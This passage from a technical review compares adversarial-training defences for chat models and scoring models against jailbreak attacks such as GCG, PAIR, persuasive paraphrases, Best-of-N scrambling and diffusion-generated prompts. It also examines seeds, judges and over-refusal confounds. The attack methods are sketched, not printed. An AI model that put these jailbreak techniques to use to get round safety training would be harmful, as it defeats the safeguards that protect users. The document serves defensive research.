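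The two LAT models faced the same kind of hidden-layer attack in training but used different methods to preserve ordinary behaviour. Their worst-case ASRs are 45 points apart, but the more robust model was badly damaged. Its score on an easy science quiz fell from 81.0% to 31.7%, and its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Such a model may fail to give harmful answers because it gives few useful answers of any kind. Dékány and colleagues report that LAT was hard to tune on Zephyr for this reason.

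### How the mix of versions changes the average effect

Whether CAT or PAP-AT made Zephyr more robust depended on the attack used to test it. CAT cut the success rate of GCG from 85% to 12.5%, a reduction of 72.5 points, while PAP-AT cut it to 55%, a reduction of 30 points. For persuasive paraphrases, PAP-AT gave the larger reduction, 85 points compared with 62.5 for CAT.

Suppose that a share $q$ of adversarial training runs use CAT and the rest use PAP-AT. The average reductions, in percentage points, are then

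$$\text{GCG: } 30+42.5\,q,\qquad \text{PAP: } 85-22.5\,q.$$

| Share of runs that use CAT | Average reduction in GCG success | Average reduction in PAP success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| 20% | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| 50% | 51.3 | 73.8 |
| 80% | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| 100% | 72.5 | 62.5 |

On average across this mixture, adversarial training helps more against persuasion than against suffixes as long as CAT's share stays below about 85%. Above that, the reverse is true, even though only the share has changed and Zephyr, the tests and both training procedures are the same. No individual model in the mixture matches the average. At an even split, the average GCG success rate is 33.8%, but each model's rate is either 12.5% or 55%.

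The comparison is confounded by training length, since CAT trained for 760 updates and PAP-AT for 300. Dékány and colleagues also ran CAT for 300 updates. GCG again succeeded 12.5% of the time, but persuasive paraphrases succeeded 47.5% of the time instead of 25%, so the contrast with PAP-AT is larger when training length is equal. With the shorter CAT run in the formula, the claim reverses at about 63% instead of 85%.

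A single pair of models could still differ by chance, especially with 40 requests. The other starting models provide a better check:

| Starting model | GCG: untrained | GCG: CAT | GCG: PAP-AT | PAP: untrained | PAP: CAT | PAP: PAP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85 | 12.5 | 55 | 87.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 37.5 | 50 | 77.5 | 60 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5 | 7.5 | 52.5 | 45 | 30 | 2.5 |
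| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 20 | 55 | 67.5 | 37.5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 5 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 30 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70 | 12.5 | 80 | 60 | 27.5 | 35 |
| Average | 68.3 | 15.8 | 60.0 | 65.8 | 35.0 | 10.8 |

All six models resisted GCG better after CAT than after PAP-AT, and five resisted persuasive paraphrases better after PAP-AT. On average, CAT also reduced the success of persuasive paraphrases and PAP-AT reduced that of GCG, but PAP-AT's effect on GCG comes almost entirely from Zephyr and Mistral. These results are strong evidence that the two procedures produce different kinds of robustness. Both use the same harmful requests, fixed refusal and loss, so the training attack is the most likely cause.

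The ranking by worst-case ASR, however, varies by model. CAT has the lower rate on Zephyr, Mistral and the larger Qwen model, and PAP-AT does on the other three.

### When training makes an attack more successful

Averaging over versions of adversarial training can also hide the fact that some increase robustness while others reduce it. On Qwen2.5 32B, PAP-AT raised the attack success rate from 70% to 80% for GCG, from 17.5% to 55% for AutoDAN, and from 10% to 17.5% for direct requests. The average across all seven tests rose from 63.2% to 65.7%, so by that measure PAP-AT did not improve robustness. CAT lowered the same average to 20.7%.

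The rises for GCG and direct requests are four and three requests, which could easily be chance. AutoDAN's rise from seven successful requests to 22 is much less likely to be chance. If a fraction $q$ of the runs use CAT, AutoDAN's success rate against this model changes by an average of $37.5-55\,q$ points. Adversarial training therefore makes AutoDAN more successful on average unless more than about 68% of the runs use CAT.

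The result comes from a single training run, so it doesn't show that PAP-AT tends to have this effect on large models. That run may have gone badly, since it left the success rate of human jailbreaks at 100% and reduced that of persuasive paraphrases, the attack used in training, only from 60% to 35%. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, by contrast, PAP-AT cut AutoDAN's success rate from 37.5% to zero and that of human jailbreaks from 100% to 2.5%. PAP-AT may have disturbed the 32-billion-parameter model's original safety training before teaching the model much to replace it. Dékány and colleagues don't investigate the increase.

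### Training on two attacks at once

CAT and PAP-AT have different weaknesses, so an obvious idea is to train one model on both attacks. DUALAT and MixAT are two ways to do this. Let $\mathcal{R}(x)$ be the set of persuasive paraphrases of a request $x$, and let $\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)$ contain every version of $x$ whose embeddings have shifted by at most $\epsilon$. The perturbation sets are

$$T_{\text{DUALAT}}(x)=\mathcal{R}(x)\cup\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon),\qquad T_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{x'+\delta : x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}.$$

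DUALAT's attack either paraphrases the request or shifts its embeddings, so the set of possible attacks is a union. MixAT combines the two changes by first paraphrasing the request and then shifting the paraphrase's embeddings, which makes its set a sum.

If the request is at 0 on a number line, two paraphrases are at 5 and 9, and $\epsilon$ is 1, then DUALAT covers everything from −1 to 1, plus the single points 5 and 9. MixAT covers everything from 4 to 6 and from 8 to 10, so only MixAT covers a new rewording at 5.5. This example shows why a sum covers more than a union, though it simplifies a great deal, since a prompt has thousands of dimensions and paraphrases differ in length.

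The formula for MixAT leaves out the region around the original request, but the training procedure includes it. Training applies the embedding attack to paraphrases in a share $\alpha$ of the batches ($\alpha=0.5$ by default) and to the original requests in the rest. As trained, MixAT therefore covers the neighbourhoods of both the original request and each paraphrase. This includes everything that DUALAT covers, because the embedding attack allows a shift of zero.

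Dékány and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for both DUALAT and MixAT on Zephyr, using the short schedule for every model. When $\alpha$ is zero, both procedures reduce to CAT. When $\alpha$ is 100%, DUALAT becomes PAP-AT, while MixAT still shifts the embeddings of every paraphrase.

| Share of batches with paraphrases | DUALAT: PAP | DUALAT: GCG | DUALAT: worst case | MixAT: PAP | MixAT: GCG | MixAT: worst case |
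|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (CAT) | 47.5 | 12.5 | 75 | 47.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| 10% | 17.5 | 15 | 47.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 30% | 15 | 22.5 | 65 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 10 | 22.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 70% | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 30 | 32.5 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 55 | 77.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Training one model against both attacks makes it more robust than the average of two models trained against one attack each. For a model trained with the short version of CAT and another trained with PAP-AT, GCG succeeds 33.8% of the time on average, and persuasive paraphrases succeed 25% of the time. For DUALAT with an even split between the two attacks, the rates are 10% and 2.5%. The combined model keeps most of the protection that each attack provides, and its worst-case ASR is 22.5%, compared with 75% and 77.5% for the two separate models.

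MixAT had a lower worst-case ASR than DUALAT at eight of the nine shares from 10% to 90%, averaging 13.9% against DUALAT's 37.8%. This supports MixAT's sum over DUALAT's union. The lowest worst-case ASR, 5%, came at a share of 60%, but MixAT's results go up and down without a trend, so they don't identify the best share.

The comparison in the last row is the most informative because PAP-AT and MixAT at 100% both train on paraphrases for the same number of updates, and the embedding attack is the only intended difference. Adding the embedding attack cut the success rate of GCG from 55% to 2.5% and the worst-case ASR from 77.5% to 12.5%. The two models answered almost the same share of XSTest requests (94.0% and 93.6%), so the MixAT model didn't become more robust by refusing more. XSTest scores vary considerably between repeated MixAT runs, so the close match is partly luck.

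Human jailbreaks succeeded 57.5% of the time against PAP-AT but 10% of the time against MixAT at 100%, which adds the embedding attack and also never trains on a plain request. Most of the improvement therefore came from the embedding attack, and the lack of plain requests can explain only part of PAP-AT's weakness to these jailbreaks.

### How far MixAT's advantage extends

At its default share, MixAT reduced the success rates of direct requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN to zero on Zephyr, with GCG at 12.5% and human jailbreaks at 5%. It did much worse on Mistral 7B, where GCG succeeded 40% of the time, slightly more than against CAT, and the worst-case ASR was 52.5%. The worst-case ASR on Llama 3 was 25%, so the paper's headline claim of a worst-case ASR below 20% fails on two of the six starting models.

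Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training samples cut GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 2.5% on Zephyr and from 22.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3. The worst-case attack success rate fell to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15% on Llama 3. The improvement against GCG is expected, since the models were trained on the same attack used to test them, and it is little evidence of robustness to attacks outside the training mixture.

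None of these procedures used BEAST or I-FSJ in training, so these two attacks give some idea of how MixAT handles attacks it wasn't trained on. BEAST, a fast search for adversarial suffixes, never succeeded against MixAT or CAT on Zephyr or Llama 3. I-FSJ, which places example exchanges before the request, succeeded 94% of the time against the original Llama 3, 8% against MixAT, and never against CAT or LAT. Training on more kinds of attack usually improved results, but not on every test.

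Dékány and colleagues also examined whether MixAT's advantage over CAT could come from stronger training of the same kind. They multiplied the small matrices added during training by a factor between 0 and 1.5, which weakens or strengthens the effect of training without retraining the model. As the factor rose, attack success fell faster for MixAT than for CAT, while MixAT stayed about as useful as CAT or more useful. Raising the factor for CAT did not make it as robust as MixAT. Above 1, both models began to lose usefulness because they refused too many harmless requests.

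The paper's explanation for MixAT's success is that paraphrases shifted by an embedding attack cover more of the space of possible attacks. The direct evidence for this is thin, consisting of similarity scores for a handful of prompts. In those scores, a paraphrase with an embedding attack was the least similar to the original request and closer to the GCG prompts. In one of the paper's examples, a paraphrase that worked on its own produced gibberish once the embedding attack was added, so the combination isn't always a stronger attack.

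### Distributional adversarial training

MixAT takes its varied wording from 40 persuasion strategies, and real users may write in ways that none of them covers. Hu and colleagues designed distributional adversarial training (DAT) around this problem. They begin with the quantity that a developer would ideally minimise:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y)\sim\tilde q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\hat y;\theta)\Big]$$

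Here $\tilde q$ is the distribution of prompts and harmful answers in natural language, and $\Delta$ is the set of shifts the embedding attack may make. Training can fall short of this ideal in two ways. The inner search may miss the most damaging shift around a prompt, or the training set may contain no prompt near the one an attacker writes. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier researchers focused on the first problem and neglected the second. A model trained this way can resist every small shift around "How do I make a bomb?" and still answer a question about how people used to make bombs.

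A language model's weaknesses can be model-specific or data-specific. A GCG suffix is model-specific because it exploits one model's parameters, and it often fails on other models. A data-specific prompt is natural text that commonly precedes a harmful answer, so models trained on similar text should share the weakness.

To find data-specific prompts, Hu and colleagues work backwards from the opening of a harmful answer with a diffusion language model called LLaDA. Ordinary language models generate text from left to right and are awkward to run in this direction, whereas LLaDA can fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. DAT then minimises

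$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},$$

where $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model. The difference in brackets contains the familiar away and toward terms, and the last term penalises drift from the original model on harmless chat. The outer averages deal with coverage, and the maximum deals with the local worst case.

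Two checks support the choice of generator. Diffusion prompts that worked on Llama 3 also worked on five other models considerably more often than GCG suffixes did. They were also the most varied of the three methods' prompts, with an average similarity of 0.178 between prompts.

The main comparison used 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and the last column gives the share of XSTest requests that the model answered. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words, random capitals and altered characters. The direct test samples 1,000 answers to the plain request. Inpainting tries prompts from the diffusion model. In each test, an attack succeeds on a behaviour if it produces at least one harmful answer.

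| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Worst case | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| | LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| | Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| | Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
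| | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

On Llama 3, DAT's worst-case attack success rate was 36%, compared with 77% to 94% for the earlier defences. DAT answered about as many harmless requests as CAT, LAT and MixAT, so extra refusals don't explain the gap. All four refused many more of these requests than the original model did. Circuit breakers appear to avoid these extra refusals, but their training data included XSTest.

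DAT combines diffusion prompts with an embedding attack. A model trained only on the diffusion prompts has the same worst-case ASR as CAT, 88%, but nearly the opposite weaknesses. Best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time against it and never against CAT, while inpainting succeeded 23% of the time against it and 88% against CAT. DAT does well on both tests. This pattern closely resembles the one on Zephyr, where PAP-AT used varied prompts, CAT used shifted embeddings and MixAT used both.

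Training against embedding and hidden-layer attacks seems to protect Llama 3 from scrambled text. Best-of-N succeeds at most 2% of the time against each of the four defended models trained on such attacks. It succeeds 56% of the time against circuit breakers and 88% against the diffusion-only model, which were both trained without them. The circuit-breaker result agrees with the earlier finding that rerouting weakens when a request has random capital letters.

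Neither *MixAT* nor Hu and colleagues trained a model on plain requests without any attack. Their comparisons show what each part adds to the other, but not how much of CAT's or PAP-AT's benefit a developer would get from ordinary refusal training.

### What the 36% depends on

DAT's lead over MixAT in the worst case comes entirely from the inpainting test. Without that test, the worst-case rate is at least the largest of the other four rates and at most their sum. On Llama 3, that puts it between 4% and 10% for MixAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT, so MixAT could well be the more robust of the two when inpainting is excluded.

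Inpainting tests DAT on the same attack used to train it, as GCG does for R2D2. Hu and colleagues reasonably respond that inpainting is the most successful attack they ran and finds weaknesses that many models share. Defenders have good reason to care about such an attack, but a test of broader coverage would need prompts from another source. The main comparison doesn't include the past-tense or translated requests that the paper uses to motivate DAT, which would be one such source.

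Two evaluations of MixAT show how much a worst-case figure depends on the list of attacks. Dékány and colleagues measured 15% for Llama 3 trained with MixAT and GCG, and Hu and colleagues measured 77% for the version that Dékány's group released. The evaluations also used different requests and judges, but in Hu and colleagues' tests only inpainting exceeded 4%.

MixAT may fail against inpainting simply because its paraphrases, which come from 40 strategies, cover less than the diffusion model's prompts do. Hu and colleagues suggest that it fails because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. This doesn't fit the training procedure very well, since only a tenth of the samples contained GCG suffixes and MixAT draws its persuasive paraphrases without using the target model.

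The comparison between DAT and CAT is not fully controlled, because their training settings differed. The paper says that all trained models share optimiser settings and that DAT took its settings from CAT, but its configuration lists contradict this. On Llama 3, CAT had twice DAT's learning rate, twice its batch size and a smaller weight on preserving harmless behaviour. On Qwen, DAT's embedding attack ran for 40 steps and CAT's for 20. These differences seem unlikely to account for the 52-point gap in worst-case ASR on Llama 3, but they could affect the smaller gaps in the table.

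A separate comparison varied the weight on harmless behaviour and the number of attack steps. DAT resisted inpainting better than CAT and MixAT at every level of XSTest compliance. Even when tuned to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the original Llama 3, it was about as robust as the earlier defences.

### The same attack prompts with different training methods

An experiment can also keep the attacks fixed and change how the model learns from them. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained five defences on the same small sets of stored prompts. The harmful half of each set contained equal numbers of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. Since the prompts never changed, this is data augmentation in the narrow sense, but it helps separate the effect of the attack from that of the rest of the procedure.

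Their own method leaves the original weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken some attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens. The table compares it with three of the other defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The tests cover nine attacks and use 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Attacks refused | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless but suspicious requests refused |
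|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 99.4 | 7.6 |
| AttentionSwitch | 99.6 | 98.0 | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 98.7 | 4.4 | 98.8 |
| Fine-tuning small added matrices | 79.2 | 80.6 | 21.6 |
| Learned vector added at one layer | 97.0 | 97.8 | 8.8 |

With the same training prompts, one method made the model easier to attack and another made it refuse almost everything. The fine-tuning results probably exaggerate how much the choice of method matters. Both fine-tuned models fell from 53% to about 24% on MMLU, roughly the score expected from guessing. Thirty examples shouldn't do this much damage, so the settings for these two baselines were presumably poor. Even so, knowing which attacks were used in training isn't enough to predict how robust or useful the model will be.

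The same experiment provides some evidence of transfer. Six of the nine test attacks were absent from training, although all of these except PAIR search for strings of tokens, much as GCG does. On another model, OpenChat 3.5, the share of PAIR prompts refused rose from 30.2% to 82.1% with AttentionSwitch and 30 training prompts, and to 92.3% with 120. The training set did include ordinary language, in human-written jailbreaks, but the protection was still broader than CAT or PAP-AT gave on some models.

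### Transfer between attacks in text-scoring models

Jailbreak experiments need a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoided this by studying models that score text, so a program could check whether an attack succeeded by comparing scores. The models included rerankers, which score a passage's relevance to a search query, and reward models. An attack that alters an irrelevant passage succeeds if the passage then ranks first, and an attack that alters a rejected answer succeeds if the answer then outscores the preferred one. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text succeeds if the text's score rises at all.

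For most training attacks, they made an altered copy $x'$ of each text $x$ in one step and added a penalty to the usual loss,

$$w\,\max\big(0,\ s(x')-s(x)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. The penalty is zero unless the alteration raises the score. The alterations were crude typing changes, token swaps chosen with HotFlip (an older relative of GCG), or the insertion of an unrelated sentence. Rerankers also trained on irrelevant passages with the query inserted. Two further procedures worked differently. PGD training shifts the embeddings, much like CAT, and paraphrase training teaches the model to score a text and its paraphrase alike.

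The table shows results for two test attacks, HotFlip, which swaps tokens, and sentence insertion. The HotFlip figure is the average number of edits the attack needed, with failures counted as 512, so a higher number means a more robust model. The sentence insertion figure is the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Training | Reranker: HotFlip edits | Reranker: insertion ASR | Reward model: HotFlip edits | Reward model: insertion ASR |
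|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 21.1 | 94 | 2.33 |
| Typing changes | 106 | 23.0 | 176 | 1.79 |
| HotFlip | 178 | 21.8 | 258 | 2.04 |
| PGD | 76 | 20.1 | 123 | 1.99 |
| Insertion | 52 | 0.20 | 142 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 55 | 21.1 | 118 | 2.23 |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 151 | 0.32 | 272 | 0.03 |

On the reranker, training against token swaps and training against inserted sentences each worked very well against the attack used in training. However, swap training did not protect against insertions, and insertion training made token swaps slightly easier. On the reward model, insertion training did protect against token swaps, raising the number of HotFlip edits needed from 94 to 142, a larger gain than PGD training gave. How far protection transfers therefore depends on the model as well as the pair of attacks.

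Combining the training attacks gave the broadest protection, as it did for chat models. The combined reranker was slightly weaker against HotFlip than the HotFlip-trained one, but it also resisted insertions almost completely. Combined training avoided the loss of usefulness common in chat models. The reranker's average score on search benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 62.4, and the reward model's accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. Adversarial training makes chat models less useful mainly through refusals, and scoring models can't refuse a request.

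Tamber and colleagues conclude that paraphrase training gives limited robustness, so they left it out of the combination. However, their experiments don't include a paraphrasing attack. They tested every other procedure against the kind of attack it trained on or a close relative, but tested paraphrase training only on transfer to other kinds of attack. Judged only on transfer, PAP-AT would also look rather poor, since it barely affected GCG on four of the six chat models.

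Another test used reinforcement learning from human feedback as an attack that was not included in the adversarial training. In this process, the chat model gradually finds answers that the reward model overrates, so it behaves like an adaptive attacker. Llama 3.1 8B stayed closer to its original behaviour when it trained with a reward model that had been trained against the combined attacks than when it trained with an ordinary one. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred its answers in about 46% of comparisons and the alternative's in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it suggests that the combined training helped against an attack that none of the training attacks imitated.

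## Variation from re-training and from the test itself

Two papers can report different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same method because they trained different models or because they tested the same model in different ways. In either case, the difference is not evidence about the training attack. For example, published ASRs for R2D2 under PAIR on HarmBench requests range from 7.5% to 60%, though both figures come from the same saved model.

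### One name, several trained models

Sheshadri and colleagues released a Llama 3 model trained with latent adversarial training (LAT). For *MixAT*, Dékány and colleagues tested that model and also trained their own with the public code. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | Original Llama 3 8B | Released LAT model | Retrained LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ASR | 90 | 40 | 67.5 |
| Human jailbreaks (ASR) | 82.5 | 25 | 52.5 |
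| PAIR (ASR) | 67.5 | 20 | 37.5 |
| GCG (ASR) | 47.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 98.0 | 63.6 | 84.4 |
| Easy science quiz (correct answers) | 79.1 | 73.1 | 57.9 |

They say they could not reproduce the released LAT model's robustness. The retrained model also answers more harmless requests and does much worse on the quiz. Which of the two models is used as the baseline affects how good other methods look. MixAT's worst-case ASR on Llama 3 is 25%, which is 15 points lower than the released LAT model's and 42.5 points lower than the retrained one's.

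"CAT" also refers to more than one procedure. Hu and colleagues gave their CAT baseline the same changes to the loss and the perturbation radius as DAT. This makes it a better control for DAT, but it differs from the procedure that Xhonneux and colleagues published. In their tests on Llama 3, Hu and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 30% of the time against the original model and 13% of the time against the CAT model. *MixAT* reports rates of 67.5% for the original model and 70% for its CAT model. The papers also used different requests, judges and attack code, so the changes to training may explain only part of this difference.

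Even a single paper may use one name for two separately trained models. *MixAT* reports in its main results that direct requests succeed against Zephyr trained with PAP-AT 17.5% of the time, and PAIR attacks 15%. In a later comparison on HarmBench requests, the rates are 25% and 32.5%. Direct requests involve no search whose result could vary between runs, so the two sets of figures probably come from separate training runs.

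### Repeating the training

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and, in MixAT, which persuasion strategies to use. A number called the seed determines these choices. Dékány and colleagues trained MixAT on Zephyr with three different seeds and got these percentages:

| Training run | PAIR | GCG | Worst case | XSTest answered | Multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
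| 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 88.4 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 74.0 | 63.8 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 62.8 | 64.2 |

The three models are equally robust in the worst case, but the share of harmless XSTest requests they answer differs by up to 25.6 points. The test itself can't be the cause, because the models always chose the most probable next token and the researchers only checked for refusals. The average share is 75.1%, but its 95% confidence interval extends about 32 points either side because the three runs vary so much.

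This makes single-run XSTest comparisons hard to interpret. When the researchers varied the share of paraphrases in MixAT's training, the XSTest score ranged from 41.2% to 93.6% without a trend. The seed could account for much of that variation, and for a good part of MixAT's 24-point lead over CAT on Zephyr.

The worst-case ASR may look stable only because it was too close to zero to vary much. Sheshadri and colleagues' three runs on Llama 3 also agreed closely, but those models were very robust too. Dékány and colleagues didn't retrain CAT or PAP-AT with new seeds, although the intermediate success rates of these models would be the most likely to change between runs.

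### Repeating the attack

Attacks also have random components. GCG samples token swaps, and PAIR and TAP use a language model to write their prompts. Dékány and colleagues ran five attacks three times against the released CAT version of Zephyr, using the same 40 requests each time. They also tested the model once on all 240 HarmBench test requests that don't concern copyright. The table gives ASRs in percent.

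| Test attack | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | 240 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 40 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| TAP | 42.5 | 27.5 | 47.5 | 38.3 |
| PAIR | 42.5 | 17.5 | 5 | 20.8 |
| AutoDAN | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| GCG | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | Not run |
| Worst case | 70 | 40 | 55 | 56.2 |

The worst-case ASR for the same model ranges from 40% to 70% across the three runs. The paper's main results for this model come from run 1, which was probably unlucky for CAT. The three-run averages are close to the results on the larger set, at 55% versus 56.2% for the worst case and 21.7% versus 20.8% for PAIR. The researchers conclude that 40 requests are a good proxy for the full set. That seems right for most of these attacks, but a single run of PAIR on 40 requests was off by a factor of two.

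PAIR's results vary more than luck on individual requests can explain. If each of the 40 requests had an independent 21.7% chance of success, the standard deviation between runs would be about 6.5 points. It was 19.1, and a spread that wide would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 sets of three runs. Something that affects a whole run must have differed between runs, perhaps the behaviour of the attacker model or of the judge that guides the search. Dékány and colleagues suggest only that it is difficult to generate equally strong attacks each time.

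These repeats suggest that some of the gap between the two LAT models may be due to chance. Their worst-case ASRs differ by 27.5 points, while the CAT model's varied by 30 points between attack runs. The quiz and XSTest scores still show that the two LAT models behave differently. The gap on human jailbreaks probably shows this too, because those jailbreaks reuse existing templates.

The same doubt applies to a finding about quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. CAT had a worst-case ASR of 67.5% when trained in 4-bit form and 87.5% when trained at higher precision, with both models tested in 4-bit form. The researchers conclude that quantisation slightly improves robustness, but the two rates differ by eight requests, and each comes from a single training run.

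### R2D2 under PAIR

R2D2's scores under PAIR vary more between papers than any others in this literature. The table gives ASRs in percent for the models that the papers call R2D2, all based on Mistral 7B.

| Evaluation | Requests | PAIR | Direct request | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* | 400 from HarmBench | 48.0 | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | First 40 from HarmBench | 60.0 | Not reported | 0 |
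| Zou and colleagues | HarmBench | 59.9 | 16.5 | 7.8 |
| Dékány and colleagues | First 40 from HarmBench without copyright | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Dékány and colleagues | 40 harmful requests from XSTest | 87.5 | 0 | Not reported |

Xhonneux et al. and Dékány et al. list the same public checkpoint (saved weights) for R2D2. Zou et al. cite *HarmBench* for their R2D2 and describe it as a model with supervised fine-tuning only. This fits the public checkpoint but doesn't confirm that they used it, so the comparison between 59.9% and 7.5% is less reliable than the one between 60% and 7.5%.

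Differences in the requests and the final judge explain little of the gap in the second comparison. Both groups took the first 40 requests from the HarmBench test set, apart from the rule about copyright, and scored the answers with the HarmBench classifier. PAIR succeeded on 24 requests in one evaluation and three in the other. Even if the true figure for Xhonneux and colleagues is the 40% that appears in their text, PAIR still succeeded on 16 requests. Zou and colleagues used the same classifier and checked its judgements by hand. Their reported figure isn't a multiple of 2.5%, so they can't have scored 40 requests once each.

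Differences in how the groups ran PAIR are a more likely cause. Dékány and colleagues ran 20 conversations in parallel for three rounds, with Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker. GPT-4o scored the answers during the search, with a cut-off of 10 out of 10. A weaker attacker would find fewer jailbreaks, and a judge that scores too generously would end the search with a poor prompt. The other two papers don't give a matching list of PAIR settings, so this explanation can't be checked. The chat template (the fixed text and markers around each message) could also differ, for example in whether it includes a system message.

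There is good evidence that the 7.5% is too low. Dékány and colleagues also tried prompts on R2D2 that PAIR had written while attacking a CAT model, and these succeeded 20% of the time. Because PAIR adapts to its target, running it against R2D2 should work at least as well as reusing prompts written for another model. Instead, it worked no better than making the harmful request without rewording it. TAP shows the same pattern, as its prompts succeeded on R2D2 25% of the time when written against the original Zephyr and 15% when written against R2D2 itself. The low scores therefore reflect those attack runs more than R2D2's robustness, and R2D2's apparent lead over CAT and PAP-AT against PAIR is not reliable.

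On the harmful XSTest requests, the ranking reverses. PAIR succeeded 87.5% of the time against R2D2, almost as often as against the original Zephyr (90%), but it never succeeded against the released CAT model. Dékány and colleagues describe the trends on the two sets as similar, which is broadly true of the other models but clearly not of R2D2.

One explanation is that R2D2 learned to refuse the style of the HarmBench requests, which are mostly commands, whereas the XSTest requests are mostly questions. But R2D2 refused all 40 XSTest requests when asked directly, so phrasing a request as a question isn't enough to make it comply.

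### Chat templates and refusals

Standard MMLU runs miss refusals because they leave out the chat template. Xhonneux and colleagues object to leaving it out, because researchers test safety with the template and a deployed chat model can't switch it off for harmless questions. The ARC science quizzes are even less suitable for detecting refusals, since they only compare the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model can't refuse.

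R2D2's MMLU score depends on whether the test uses the chat template. Xhonneux and colleagues tested R2D2 without the template and measured 61.7%, slightly above the original Zephyr's 60.3%, although R2D2 refused more than half of their harmless commands in chat. When Dékány and colleagues added the template, R2D2's score fell from 56.1% to 47.8%, while the original Zephyr's fell only from 56.2% to 55.6%.

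Testing with the template doesn't reveal every refusal problem. MT-Bench uses the template, but Xhonneux and colleagues argue that R2D2 can still look useful on that benchmark because it mainly refuses commands like those in its training data. To measure how much politeness helps an attacker, they wrote polite versions of the HarmBench requests. These succeeded 52.5% of the time against the original Zephyr, 12.5% against R2D2 and never against their own adversarially trained Zephyr. The rate for R2D2 is far lower than their informal chats with it suggested.

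Refusals also distort robustness figures. A model that refuses every prompt has an ASR of zero, and partial over-refusal lowers the ASR too. Suppose the original Zephyr were changed only to refuse 57.5% of all commands at random, which is the share of harmless commands that R2D2 refused. Direct requests would succeed 36% of the time instead of 85%, even though the model couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without a refusal rate measured on harmless prompts of the same style and template.

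Refusal rates measured on the same model also differ between papers. Dékány and colleagues report that the original Llama 3 8B answered 98.0% of the harmless XSTest requests, while Hu and colleagues report 66.0% and Yousefpour and colleagues had found 85.1%. Nobody had retrained this model, so the groups must have prompted it or scored its answers differently. As a result, CAT appears to lower the share of requests Llama 3 answers by about 50 percentage points in Dékány and colleagues' paper and 20 in Hu and colleagues' paper, although the two CAT models answer nearly the same share (48.4% and 46.4%).

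### Judges

A different judge can give a different ASR for the same answers. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier had marked several harmful answers to their polite requests as safe, so the 12.5% for R2D2 may be an underestimate. Hu and colleagues used StrongREJECT instead and counted any answer scoring above 0.5 as harmful, so their rates depend on that threshold.

If a judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the measured rate is

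$$\text{measured ASR}=s\,p+f\,(1-p),$$

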